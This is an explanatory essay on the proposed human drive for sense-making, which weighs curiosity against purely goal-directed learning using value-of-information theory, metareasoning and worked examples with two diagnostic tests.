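# The value of a drive to understand, compared with purely goal-directed thinking

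## What is a drive to make sense of things?

The drive for sense-making is a proposed innate human motive that makes it pleasant to understand something better and unpleasant to notice a gap in one's understanding, whether or not the understanding is useful. Zachary Wojtowicz, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who work between psychology and economics, make the fullest case for it. They class it with hunger, thirst and the need for sleep, and argue that people look for explanations much as they look for food.

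The motive needs explaining because much of what people try to understand has no visible use to them. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, give examples that include the causes of the Bolshevik revolution, the history of jazz and gossip at the next table. Scholars put millions of hours into such questions, often without pay, and whole industries sell novels, films and puzzles to people who enjoy working things out. *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* cites studies in which people make sacrifices to learn things they have no practical use for. Wojtowicz and his co-authors argue that figuring things out often brings large practical benefits that nobody could have predicted. If they are right, a creature that seeks understanding for its own sake may end up better off than one that waits for a practical reason, even though it has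 less time to gather food and watch for predators. That would help explain why natural selection did not favour creatures that cared only about practical matters.

### Rewards, drives and goals

Much of the vocabulary for testing that reply comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes an agent that, at each step, observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward signal, a number that scores how well it is doing. Actions that lead to good scores become more likely. The agent tries to maximise the total reward it can expect over the future, so it may have to give up some reward now to get more later, though later rewards usually count for less. As it learns, it adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A commuter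 who cycles on dry days and takes the bus when it rains follows a policy, and might change it after getting soaked a few times on days that began dry.

A primary reinforcer, such as food or water, rewards behaviour without first having been linked to another reward. Money is a secondary reinforcer. Coins mean nothing to a small child until the child learns that they buy sweets, and they lose their force as a reward if that link lapses for long enough. A drive is an innate urge to reach a goal or meet a need. Hunger, for example, is a drive, and food is the primary reinforcer that satisfies it. If people have a drive for sense-making, then understanding is also a primary reinforcer, and a child can enjoy an explanation without first learning that explanations lead to other rewards.

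A student who works through a mathematics problem for prize money wants an outside reward. The small pleasure of seeing why the solution works is an intrinsic reward, one that depends on the agent's own learning or experience and not on success at an outside task. Barto warns that the line is hard to draw formally, since in an animal even the reward signal for eating arises inside the nervous system. The exact line hardly matters for learning, because an agent can add the two kinds of reward and pursue the sum. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning can take from human reasoning about causes, describes this as the usual formal treatment of curiosity.

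A cognitive investment is time, attention or effort that someone spends now on knowledge that may be useful later. An example is spending an evening learning how a bicycle's gears work when nothing is broken. A purely goal-directed agent makes such investments only to serve its other goals. It will read the timetable for a train it plans to catch but skip the history of the railway. It can still plan far ahead: if it wants to become a surgeon, it will study anatomy for years. Economists have often pictured people this way. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2025) traces the picture to George Stigler, who in 1961 introduced the idea that people spend resources on information only as far as it improves their decisions.

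### Why understanding needs a motive

Most understanding happens automatically, which raises the question of why it would need a motive. People don't decide to understand a sentence in their own language, or to see a table as solid and flat. Chater and Loewenstein (2016) raise this objection to their own proposal in *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making*. If making sense of things is a reflex, like blinking when something flies at one's face, one would expect it to involve no pleasure or discomfort.

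Their answer is based on body temperature. Sweating, changes in blood flow and the raising of hairs on the skin help keep the body near its normal temperature, and none of them depends on feeling hot or cold. In places where these processes are not enough, the unpleasant feeling of cold leads people to do something no reflex could do, such as putting on a sweater or finding a blanket. Because it is a feeling and not a reflex, they can also weigh it against other wants, such as keeping the fuel bill low or looking stylish.

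Chater and Loewenstein think understanding works in the same way. Perception and language automatically process whatever reaches them, as digestion processes whatever a person eats, but somebody has to supply the material. Chater and Loewenstein illustrate this with a row of irregular shapes that look like nonsense at first. Once viewers learn that the shapes are the first six letters of the alphabet in block capitals, partly covered over, they can suddenly read them, because that fact was all their automatic processing lacked. The drive for sense-making leads people to look for such facts, which may only require shifting their gaze or searching their memory, but may also lead them to take a course, hire a private detective or fund a research programme.

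Like other drives, the drive to make sense of things brings pleasure when it is satisfied and discomfort when it is not. The pleasure generally grows with the strength of the drive. Cold water on the hands, for example, is pleasant on a hot day because the body is too warm. Similarly, Chater and Loewenstein cite a finding by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan that people enjoy an answer more when they have a moment to think about the question first than when they get both together. The discomfort is what people feel when they can't solve a riddle or when they leave an unfinished mystery novel on the train.

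The strength of these feelings depends on more than how much is explained. Chater and Loewenstein propose that importance matters, so working out why a friend has turned cold satisfies more than finishing a Sudoku. Expectations matter too. A blurred page of text is irritating, but museum visitors feel no frustration at the blank walls between paintings, because they don't expect those to make sense. Losses also weigh more than gains, so someone who thinks they understand a situation and then finds they don't feels worse than before they started, although they know no less. Chater and Loewenstein base these assumptions of their model on wider research into how people respond to gains and losses, and did not measure the effects for sense-making itself.

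The comparison with temperature is weakest on the idea of a target. The feeling of cold stops when the body returns to its target temperature, but understanding has no obvious target. The psychologist Robert White raised a related objection in 1959, after Harry Harlow and colleagues had posited a "manipulation drive" to explain why monkeys persisted at mechanical puzzles. As Barto recounts, White held that adding exploration or manipulation to the list of drives would stretch the concept beyond recognition. Exploration meets no bodily deficit and has no moment of completion like the end of a meal. An exploring animal may even look for novelty, which raises the supposed drive instead of lowering it. White preferred to speak of a general urge towards competence, meaning the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings.

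This is a serious objection to Clark Hull's theory, which White had in mind and which holds that every reward ultimately comes from reducing a bodily need. It is a weaker objection to Chater and Loewenstein, who use "drive" in the looser dictionary sense of an innate urge. The argument about the drive's value assumes even less, only that gains in understanding are rewarding from the start, without any calculation of what they will be good for. White and Harlow agreed on that point.

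### Curiosity, boredom and flow

People rarely speak of a drive for sense-making, but they have familiar words for feelings that seem to belong to it. The closest is curiosity, which Golman and Loewenstein, in *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, describe as the wish for one specific piece of missing information. They trace it to a wider desire to make sense of the world. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that curiosity may be a special case of the drive, since the two have the same mixture of pleasure and deprivation. On their account, both also solve the problem of deciding what to learn without working out the value of every fact.

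In Chater and Loewenstein's model, curiosity arises when a person sees that they could immediately make more sense of something than they do now. This can happen when they meet something baffling, such as a headline written to make no sense until the reader clicks on it. It can also happen when they already know many unconnected facts and suspect that one more would tie them together, as when a scientist hears of a theory that might organise the data in the field. The model also explains why curiosity can vanish quickly. Someone walking behind a stranger may badly want to see the stranger's face, but lose that wish when the stranger turns a corner, because they can no longer satisfy it. Hunger, by contrast, persists even when food is unavailable.

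In the same model, people feel bored when they make less sense of things than they expected to and can find nothing better to think about. Even a useful task can be boring, as when a person watching a radar screen for rare enemy aircraft knows that the work is vital but still finds it very dull. This case separates Chater and Loewenstein's account from a rival one, in which boredom depends on whether a person sees the task as valuable. Lying awake at night offers very little stimulation, yet people rarely say that it bores them. Chater and Loewenstein suggest that this is because people expect to make little sense of anything at that hour.

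The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called complete absorption in an activity "flow". In this state, people expect to make sense of a great deal, and they do. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe boredom and flow as complementary: boredom moves attention away from an activity when something else seems more promising, and flow keeps it there when nothing better is likely to turn up. People can't simply decide to feel either one. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz class both, along with curiosity, as feelings that steer attention by changing how pleasant it is to attend to something. The final choice remains with the person, so a bored student can keep practising scales but will find it unpleasant.

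*Same Same but Different*, a chapter on the nature of boredom, also says that boredom's function is to drive exploration, but it distinguishes boredom from the mere opposite of flow, which is roughly how Chater and Loewenstein treat it. *Insight-seeking is consistent across domains and distinct from other forms of curiosity* (Mercier, Dubourg and Mercier, 2025) examines the appetite for the feeling of insight, which can come from a scientific discovery, a riddle or the end of a whodunit. The reported consistency fits a general drive towards explanation rather well. The distinctness fits less well with the idea that every kind of curiosity is a case of that drive, so that part of the proposal is best treated as unsettled.

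### From artificial curiosity to the forecasting argument

The idea has roots in both psychology and computer science. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace it in psychology to William James, who wrote in 1890 of a gap in knowledge, and to Daniel Berlyne, who in 1960 connected curiosity with an animal's discomfort under uncertainty. In computer science, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, which predicts how the environment will react, and built a program that received reward as its predictions became more reliable. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described human curiosity as a form of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in what one knows or understands. In 1998 the psychologist Alison Gopnik connected the feeling of having explained something with the satisfaction of a drive to form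 theories. Chater and Loewenstein (2016) widened the subject from missing facts to how well a person makes sense of things in general, which they proposed to measure by how briefly the person can describe what they know. The 2022 chapter added the forecasting argument that a built-in reward for understanding makes up for people's limited ability to predict what knowledge will be worth.

Schmidhuber's design is still recognisable in current work. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper about agents built on language models, identifies four features that recur in computational accounts of curiosity. The agent has a component that predicts its environment, keeps updating that component, receives a reward when the component improves, and chooses its actions to gain that reward. Psychologists and engineers have arrived at similar proposals, though an engineer can add such a reward to a program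 without showing that the program needed it.

The forecasting argument rests on three claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true. First, the benefits of learning must be so hard to forecast that an agent relying on its forecasts would learn too little. Second, a drive for sense-making must compensate for this, so the understanding it encourages must be useful often enough to make up for the time that goes into crosswords and gossip. Third, goals alone must not work as well. An agent that took no pleasure in understanding might still notice that those who know more tend to get more of what they want, and study widely for that reason. If this worked as well for the agent as curiosity does for people, the drive for sense-making would be a feature of human beings rather than something every capable agent needs.

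## Why is the payoff of learning so hard to forecast?

A purely goal-directed agent has to put a value on knowledge before it has the knowledge. Ronald Howard of Stanford worked out how to do this in 1966 and called it information value theory. The value of information is the payoff an agent can expect if it learns something before it acts, minus the payoff it can expect if it acts on what it already knows.

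*The Value of Information in War* illustrates Howard's idea with a person who must decide whether to buy an umbrella before a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Rain would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average. Suppose that the umbrella costs $20. Buying it is then the better choice. But someone who could see a perfect forecast first would buy the umbrella only if rain was coming, and would spend $2 on average. The forecast saves $18, so that is the most anyone should pay for it. In general:

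value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here e is something the agent might find out, such as "rain" or "no rain", and P(e) is its probability. EU(a) is the payoff the agent expects from action a given what it knows now, and EU(a | e) is the payoff it expects from a after learning e. "Max" means that the agent chooses the best available action. The agent therefore needs a separate decision for each thing it might find out. De Neufville explains in an MIT lecture that a test with five possible results requires five revisions of the probabilities and five choices.

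On this definition, information is worth something only if it might change what the agent does. If the umbrella were free and weighed nothing, a sensible person would carry it whatever the forecast, so the forecast would be worth nothing to them.

### Why an ideal agent needs no drive

The statistician David Blackwell studied when one experiment is better than another for everyone, whatever they are trying to decide. This is the case exactly when one could imitate the worse experiment by adding noise to the results of the better one. For example, a weather report on a crackling radio is no better for any listener than the same report heard clearly. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended this condition to experiments with any number of outcomes. Having no experiment is the extreme case, since anyone can imitate it by throwing the results away, so a free experiment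 never lowers a lone decision maker's expected payoff.

In 1967 another statistician, I. J. Good, gave a short proof of this last point, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through step by step. For each action a and each possible result e, multiply the probability of the result by the payoff that the action would bring on average if that result came up. Call this number f(a, e). An agent that skips the experiment has to pick one action and add up its numbers across all the results. An agent that runs the experiment can pick the best action for each result separately. Its total can't be smaller, because it could always pick the same action every time:

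Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

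In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes the proof's conditions explicit. The experiment must be free and must not spoil the thing it examines. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. The result also depends on the theory of choice, and it fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent values an act partly as a sign of how things already stand. Such an agent may refuse a free experiment because the choice it expects to make afterwards would be a sign that things already stand badly.

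Knowledge can also be a disadvantage when other people are involved, which is why the result concerns an agent acting alone. *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making* gives the example of the game of chicken, which favours a player who can convince the other that they are irrationally committed to a risky course. This is harder for a player who obviously understands the danger.

Skyrms also shows that the result doesn't require new data. It holds for an agent that only thinks about a subject and may have a sudden insight, as long as its present probabilities match the average of those it expects to hold afterwards. For such an agent, free understanding, like free information, never lowers the expected payoff.

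An ideal agent doesn't need a drive to understand. It would accept any knowledge that required no time, effort or money, and would otherwise weigh the knowledge's value against what it required. A drive to understand could only lead such an agent away from the best plan. The case for the drive therefore rests on how real agents fall short of this ideal.

### Many futures and missing uses

Knowledge can be useful for a very long time, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead an agent looks. Suppose each week can turn out in only two ways that matter to the agent. Then there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories after ten weeks, about a million after twenty, and 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, after a year. If the agent also chooses between two actions each week, the total for the year is 4⁵², which is about 2 followed by 31 zeros. To value a piece of knowledge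 exactly, the agent would have to consider what difference it makes in each of these histories.

Forecasting is easier than this count suggests when many histories have the same result. If only the number of wet weeks matters, a year has 53 cases to consider instead of 4.5 quadrillion, and good planning methods exploit such overlaps. These methods help less when the usefulness of knowledge depends on the details of a person's life. Whether knowing some French is useful may depend on which job a person takes, whom they marry and where their car breaks down.

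What an agent learns first also changes what is worth learning next. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of an agent that explores a new part of a maze and finds no reward there. The exploration is still useful because the agent can now concentrate on the smaller area that remains. Watching television might give the agent more information, but that information is worth nothing if it can't help the agent get more reward.

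To value the first finding, the agent has to plan what it would investigate next. Suppose it can investigate one of ten yes-or-no questions in each of three rounds, with repeats allowed. A plan names one question for the first round, two for the second (one for each answer to the first) and four for the third. That makes seven choices among ten questions, or 10⁷ plans. A fourth round raises the number to 10¹⁵. The agent can avoid listing every plan by working backwards from the last round, but it still has to find the best choice after every possible series of answers.

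A faster computer would help with both of these problems, but not when an agent's model of the world leaves out the uses of what it might learn. The umbrella problem comes with a complete list of actions, outcomes and payoffs. Someone deciding whether to read a history of Venice doesn't know which of their future decisions the book might affect, so they have no such list to put into the formula. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein think that in most cases people's models of the world are too incomplete to give a meaningful estimate of what a piece of information is worth. Good's proof doesn't help here either, because it starts from a list of actions and hypotheses.

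### The cost of working it out

Even when an agent could calculate the value of learning something, the calculation takes time and effort that it could have spent on learning. Computer scientists call reasoning about how much to reason "metareasoning". In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a standard for it, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. This applies Howard's idea to the agent's own thinking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result of thinking as internal information, which an agent can value just as it would external information.

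The payoff of learning is hard to forecast because estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. A careful agent would first have to decide whether the estimate was worth making, then whether that decision was worth the effort, and so on. Philosophers call this the regress problem. Thorstad (2022) describes it as a paradox of bounded rationality, because adding mental limits to a model of rational choice produces an endless series of higher-order decisions. The paper also offers a solution.

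*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) examines the problem mathematically, using the example of a Mars rover that sees a sandstorm coming. The longer the rover plans, the better its next move is likely to be, but planning uses energy and leaves it exposed to the storm. At every moment it must either keep planning or follow the best plan it has so far. The paper proves that finding the ideal mix of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem, so the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the time needed for planning alone.

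That result still means that deciding how long to plan takes appreciably more work than the planning itself. The rover might even have to finish its plan to find out how long it should have spent on it. The proof also assumes that the rover knows in advance how its planning will progress. Lin concludes that ideal metareasoning is impractical, and that it raises the same question again of how long to spend on it.

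In practice, an agent can end the regress by using a rule that takes little computation, without asking whether it is the best one. Lin's programs estimated the value of one more step of thinking as if no more thinking would follow. This ignores anything that later thinking might add, but the programs made a new estimate at every step and performed well. Russell and Wefald had earlier applied their ideas to a program that plays Othello, with results that *Selecting Computations* (2012) calls encouraging. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) found that a program choosing which measurements to take could save a good deal of computation by estimating their value only roughly, with little loss.

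The regress is therefore a strong objection to exact forecasts but a much weaker one to rough forecasts, which only need to lead to better choices than an agent would make without them. The usual shortcut is to value one step of learning at a time, but this can go badly wrong when the benefit comes only after several steps.

### When a little information is worth nothing

Suppose an agent has to guess whether the world is in state A (probability 0.7) or state B (probability 0.3). A correct guess pays 1. Without more information, the agent guesses A and expects a payoff of 0.7. It can also buy one or both of two independent tests, each of which is 70% accurate and costs 0.02.

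If the agent can run only one test, a result of A makes it more confident in its guess of A. A result of B has a probability of 0.42, half from cases in which the state is B (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) and half from cases in which the state is A and the test is wrong (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). After a result of B, the two states are therefore equally likely, and the agent gains nothing by switching its guess. Since neither result makes switching better, the test is worth 0, and using it would leave the agent 0.02 worse off.

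Two tests together are a different matter:

| Results | Probability | Probability of A afterwards | Best guess | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.37 | 0.93 | A | 0.93 |
| One of each | 0.42 | 0.70 | A | 0.70 |
| Both B | 0.21 | 0.30 | B | 0.70 |

When both results are B, the agent should switch, which raises its chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.7. This happens 21% of the time, so the two tests together are worth 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084 before costs.

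An agent that evaluates each test on its own runs neither and stays at 0.7. Running both from the outset would leave a net gain of 0.044 after deducting 0.04 for the tests. An agent that plans two steps ahead does better. It runs the first test and stops if the result is A, because the second test could not then change its guess. If the result is B, which has probability 0.42, it runs the second. The average deduction is 0.02 + 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.0284, so the net gain is about 0.056.

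The payoff of learning is also hard to forecast in real programs. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) describes this problem in Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many ways the game could continue. If a program values each simulation as though it were the last one before the move, it often calculates a value of zero and stops too early, although a batch of simulations would have been worth the time.

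In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that such a slow start follows from conditions that look ordinary. They considered information that can come in any amount from zero up, such as hours of market research. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate the conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. There are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many signals the agent might receive. The probability of each signal changes smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. At zero, the agent's best action is the same whatever the signal, and it changes continuously as information increases from there.

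Under these conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at the start, so a small enough amount is worth almost nothing even relative to its size. Free information can't have negative value, so unless this information is always useless, each extra bit must be worth more than the last over some range. An agent that pays a constant price per unit will therefore never buy a very small amount. As the price falls, it will go straight from buying nothing to buying a sizable amount.

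Suppose the accuracy of the single test rises gradually from 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Up to 70%, no result gives the agent a reason to change its guess, so the test is worth nothing. Above 70%, its value rises steadily, to 0.1 at 80% accuracy and 0.3 for a perfect test. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the general pattern. When an agent has a limited number of sensible actions, each remains the best one over a range of beliefs, and information that leaves the agent's beliefs inside that range doesn't change what it does.

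Later work found important exceptions. Chade and Schlee show that even a little information can be valuable at once to an agent that is undecided between two actions. The agent with two tests is in this position if its first result is B. The second test then raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2 compared with the 0.02 deducted for taking it. A little information can also be valuable if it is rare but decisive. Suppose that an alarm never sounds in state A and sounds only 1% of the time in state B. It would rarely sound, but when it did, the agent would know the state was B. The alarm is worth 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, and its value grows in proportion to how often it sounds in state B.

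The payoff of learning also depends on how the information accumulates. In one model that Chade and Schlee discuss, consumers pay for information about a product's quality, and even a small purchase has a positive marginal value. They contrast this with a firm that learns about demand by moving its price away from a level that reveals nothing. A slight price change affects sales only slightly, and the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, so the firm learns almost nothing. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies kinds of information whose first small amount has no marginal value for anyone, whatever they want.

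Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far the agent can expect its beliefs to move, for example by the expected fall in its uncertainty. If the agent always gets the most useful information of a given amount, the first small amount has a positive marginal value, and marginal value never rises after that. If it always gets the least useful information of that amount, the first small amount is worth nothing for almost any starting belief. A little learning is therefore valuable if the agent can pick out what will be useful, but an agent that can't forecast the uses of knowledge will have trouble doing that.

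Chade and Schlee call their conditions strong, but they think it is difficult to rule out increasing returns in any very general model. They give an example in which every further observation is worth more than the one before. Changing the units used to measure information doesn't remove increasing returns as a problem, because the cost changes along with the value. But Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved that, with finitely many states and actions, the value of an extra observation eventually falls as observations accumulate.

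### How far do the obstacles reach?

Many everyday questions have none of these difficulties. Hosiasson's 1931 paper describes a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. There is only one decision, its outcome will be known within a day, and the photographer can easily compare the loss from a wasted trip with the value of the pictures. Deciding whether to telephone someone in the town for a weather report therefore takes only a moment. Deciding whether to look up a train time or check if the milk has gone off is just as quick. A purely goal-directed agent would handle such questions well, and a drive for sense-making would add little.

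The payoff of learning is hardest to forecast when the knowledge is general, lasts for years and becomes useful only in combination with other knowledge. A single algebra lesson, for example, may not change anything a student does, and its value depends on later lessons and on a career the student hasn't chosen yet.

The difficulty of forecasting doesn't by itself show that an agent would learn too little, because a poor forecast can also be too high. The argument needs forecasts that tend to be too low, and there are two reasons to expect this from an agent that counts only the benefits it can see. First, valuing a single step at a time leaves out the chance to learn more afterwards. The agent is free to ignore that chance, so including it could never lower the estimate. Second, the agent leaves out uses it hasn't thought of. Good's result is that free knowledge does no harm on average to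 a lone agent that uses it properly, so including these uses would normally raise the estimate. Some agents leave out even more. Lidayan and colleagues point out that common reinforcement learning algorithms don't inherently take the value of information into account at all.

An agent that guesses at these missing benefits could still guess too high. Learning too little is a mistake only if the learning would have been worth its cost. In the example with two tests, planning ahead is worth about 0.056 when each test costs 0.02, but if each test cost more than about 0.059, even the best plan for using them would lose money. The agent that looks only one step ahead would then be right to buy nothing, and a drive that made it buy the tests would leave it worse off.

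## How does a drive get round the forecasting problem?

A drive for sense-making rewards an agent as soon as it understands something, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the understanding will be good for. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein argue in *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making* that people have such a drive for this reason. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

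1. Learning takes time and effort now, but much of its benefit comes later.
2. Forecasting that benefit case by case takes more effort than it saves, or is impossible.
3. An agent that relies on such forecasts therefore learns too little.
4. The agent can measure a gain in understanding at once, from data it already has.
5. Better understanding is useful on average, even when nobody can say how.
6. A reward for gains in understanding therefore makes up the shortfall.

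The difficulty of forecasting supports the argument up to premise 3, at least for agents that count only the benefits they can foresee. The argument supports a drive only if understanding is also easy to measure and useful on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the drive to a government subsidy for basic research. Both encourage the search for knowledge before anyone knows its use.

### Looking back instead of ahead

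An agent with a drive to understand can judge a history of Venice by how much better it can explain what it knows after reading the book, so it doesn't have to consider every later decision that the book might affect. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate this with the text "GNIKAMESNES". A reader has to remember eleven letters until they notice that the text is "sensemaking" spelled backwards, after which they only have to remember one word and an instruction to reverse it. If each letter, word or instruction counts as one unit, the description shrinks from eleven units to two, and the reward for the insight is the nine units saved.

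This calculation does not involve the future. The reward for the insight would be nine units whether the text was a password the person needed every day or a scribble they would never see again. An exact forecast for a year of weekly choices covers 4⁵² possible histories, but measuring the gain takes one subtraction, however long the knowledge stays useful. Other measures of understanding, such as information gain, share this advantage.

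The agent doesn't need a perfect measure either. Chater and Loewenstein point out that no program can find the shortest description of every set of data. The drive only has to compare the agent's previous best description with the better one it has just found.

A measure of past data can guide an agent towards useful knowledge because patterns often continue. Someone who realises that a neighbour's dog barks only when the post arrives can describe a month of barking in one sentence and predict when it will bark tomorrow. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, seeking shorter descriptions is useful mainly because it makes people look for regularities, which help them predict and control the world, and to a lesser extent because it saves space in memory.

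The agent still has to do some forecasting, because it must choose what to study before it knows how much it will understand. But this forecast is much easier, since it covers only how much the agent will come to understand in the next hour, and the agent finds out within that hour whether it was right. A reader who learned a lot from the first three chapters of a book can reasonably expect to learn something from the fourth. By contrast, someone who guesses at sixteen what French will be worth to them may wait decades to find out.

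### Why evolution rewards eating

Hunger solves a similar problem. A person who eats because food tastes good doesn't have to calculate how the meal will affect their chances of survival. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose that the pleasure of eating already encodes its expected survival value, and that many or all motivational states exist because people can't reason everything through.

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain why evolution would make people want things other than descendants, even though reproductive success depends on descendants. They show that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, and natural selection can change what they like far more easily than what they know. A mutation that makes carrots taste slightly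 better can spread without any animal knowing about vitamin A. Even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and no individual could learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use that knowledge.

In their model, an agent can accept or reject an opportunity such as a meal. Let Δ be the amount by which accepting really raises its chance of success, and δ the agent's estimate of that amount. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth an extra y in itself, so the agent accepts whenever y + δ is above zero. The best value of y satisfies:

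E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting makes no difference on average. If it already judges these borderline cases correctly, the best y is zero, and evolution does not favor making eating pleasant.

In one of their examples, when an agent estimates the benefit of a meal at δ, the true benefit averages a + bδ, and the best reward for eating is a/b. Suppose that a is 0.1 and b is 0.5. An agent that estimates the benefit at 0.4 is too optimistic, since the true average is 0.3. But an agent that estimates it at −0.1 refuses a meal with an average benefit of 0.05. It wrongly refuses meals whenever its estimate lies between −0.2 and 0, and a reward of 0.2 for eating corrects all of these mistakes. This works even if most of the agent's estimates are too high, because it would accept those meals anyway.

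Samuelson and Swinkels don't discuss curiosity, but their result applies equally when the opportunity is a chance to learn something. A purely goal-directed agent could overrate most of the subjects it studies and still benefit from a drive, as long as it underrates the ones it only just decides to skip. The result also implies that the ideal reward depends on how badly the agent misjudges borderline cases, not on how valuable the knowledge is. An agent that can already see why it should look up a train time therefore needs no extra reward for doing so, however important the journey.

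### Pleasure and discomfort

Like hunger, the drive for sense-making has two sides: pleasure at an insight and discomfort at a gap in understanding. Wojtowicz and colleagues say the discomfort grows as the gap becomes more obvious, much as hunger is worst when there is food on the table. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020) also distinguish two sides to the feeling of curiosity in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*.

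The discomfort of not knowing and the enjoyment of finding out both push people to answer questions already on their minds. But a creature that felt only the discomfort would do best to avoid new riddles, while one that also enjoys solving them has a reason to look for more.

Samuelson and Swinkels suggest why a drive might need discomfort as well as pleasure. If evolution only made steak more enjoyable, people would be keener both to eat the steak in front of them and to go on dangerous hunts. If they instead feel bad about leaving a steak uneaten only when it is within reach, the steak becomes harder to refuse but hunting is no more tempting. This helps when people's judgement about hunting is more reliable than their judgement about eating. Similarly, discomfort at an unfinished puzzle can keep someone working on it without making them travel across the country to find another.

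The discomfort motivates people only because they can't turn it off. *The Economics of Attention* points out that anyone who could choose their feelings would choose not to have the unpleasant ones.

There is some experimental evidence for the unpleasant side. Van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021), in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, showed people vases of twenty red and blue marbles, with a sum of money attached to each colour. A random draw that nobody could influence decided how much each person won or lost. One group of 34 people rated how happy they were that each lottery would take place, and another 34 rated how curious they were about the outcome. When the outcome was more uncertain, curiosity ratings were higher and happiness ratings were slightly lower.

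The researchers measured uncertainty by how widely the possible payments varied, so the drop in happiness may partly reflect a dislike of financial risk. The effects of uncertainty were much the same when people knew they would never see the outcome. This result fits poorly with Chater and Loewenstein's model, in which curiosity depends on a chance to satisfy it.

### A reward for each bit

The example with two tests shows how a reward for understanding can replace planning. State A has a probability of 0.7, and each test is 70% accurate and lowers the payoff by 0.02. The best plan is to run one test, then run the other only if the first result is B, but an agent that considers the value of only one test at a time never runs the first.

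Now give the short-sighted agent a reward of w for each bit of information it gains. It still looks only one step ahead, but it values a test as follows:

value of a test = expected improvement in the guess + w × expected information gain − 0.02

To calculate the information gain, let p be the probability that the agent gives to state A. Its uncertainty in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

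This is 1 bit when the two states are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. At the start, p is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.881 bits. The first test gives A with probability 0.58, and that result raises p to 0.49/0.58 = 0.845 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.623 bits. It gives B with probability 0.42, and that result lowers p to 0.5 and raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. The average uncertainty after the test is 0.58 × 0.623 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.781 bits, so the expected gain is 0.881 − 0.781 = 0.100 bits.

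If the first result is B, the agent starts the second test with 1 bit of uncertainty. Either result will leave one state with a probability of 0.7, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.881 bits, a gain of 0.119 bits. If the first result is A, the agent starts the second test with 0.623 bits. The second result will be A with probability 0.638, leaving 0.377 bits, or B with probability 0.362, leaving 0.881 bits. The average is 0.560 bits, so the expected gain is 0.063 bits.

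| Choice | Improvement in the guess | Information gain in bits | Value to the agent | When it runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100w − 0.02 | w above 0.20 |
| Second test after a B | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.18 + 0.119w | always |
| Second test after an A | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063w − 0.02 | w above 0.32 |

With w between about 0.20 and 0.32, the short-sighted agent makes the same choices as the agent that plans two steps ahead. After paying for the tests, it earns about 0.756 on average, not counting the reward for information. Below that range, it runs no tests and earns 0.7. Above it, the agent always runs both tests and earns about 0.744, because after a result of A it pays 0.02 for a test that can't change its guess.

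In this example, a drive that is too strong does much less damage than no drive at all, partly because only two tests are available. If the agent could run as many as it liked, a strong drive would keep it testing long after it had settled on a guess, until the next test offered fewer than 0.02/w bits.

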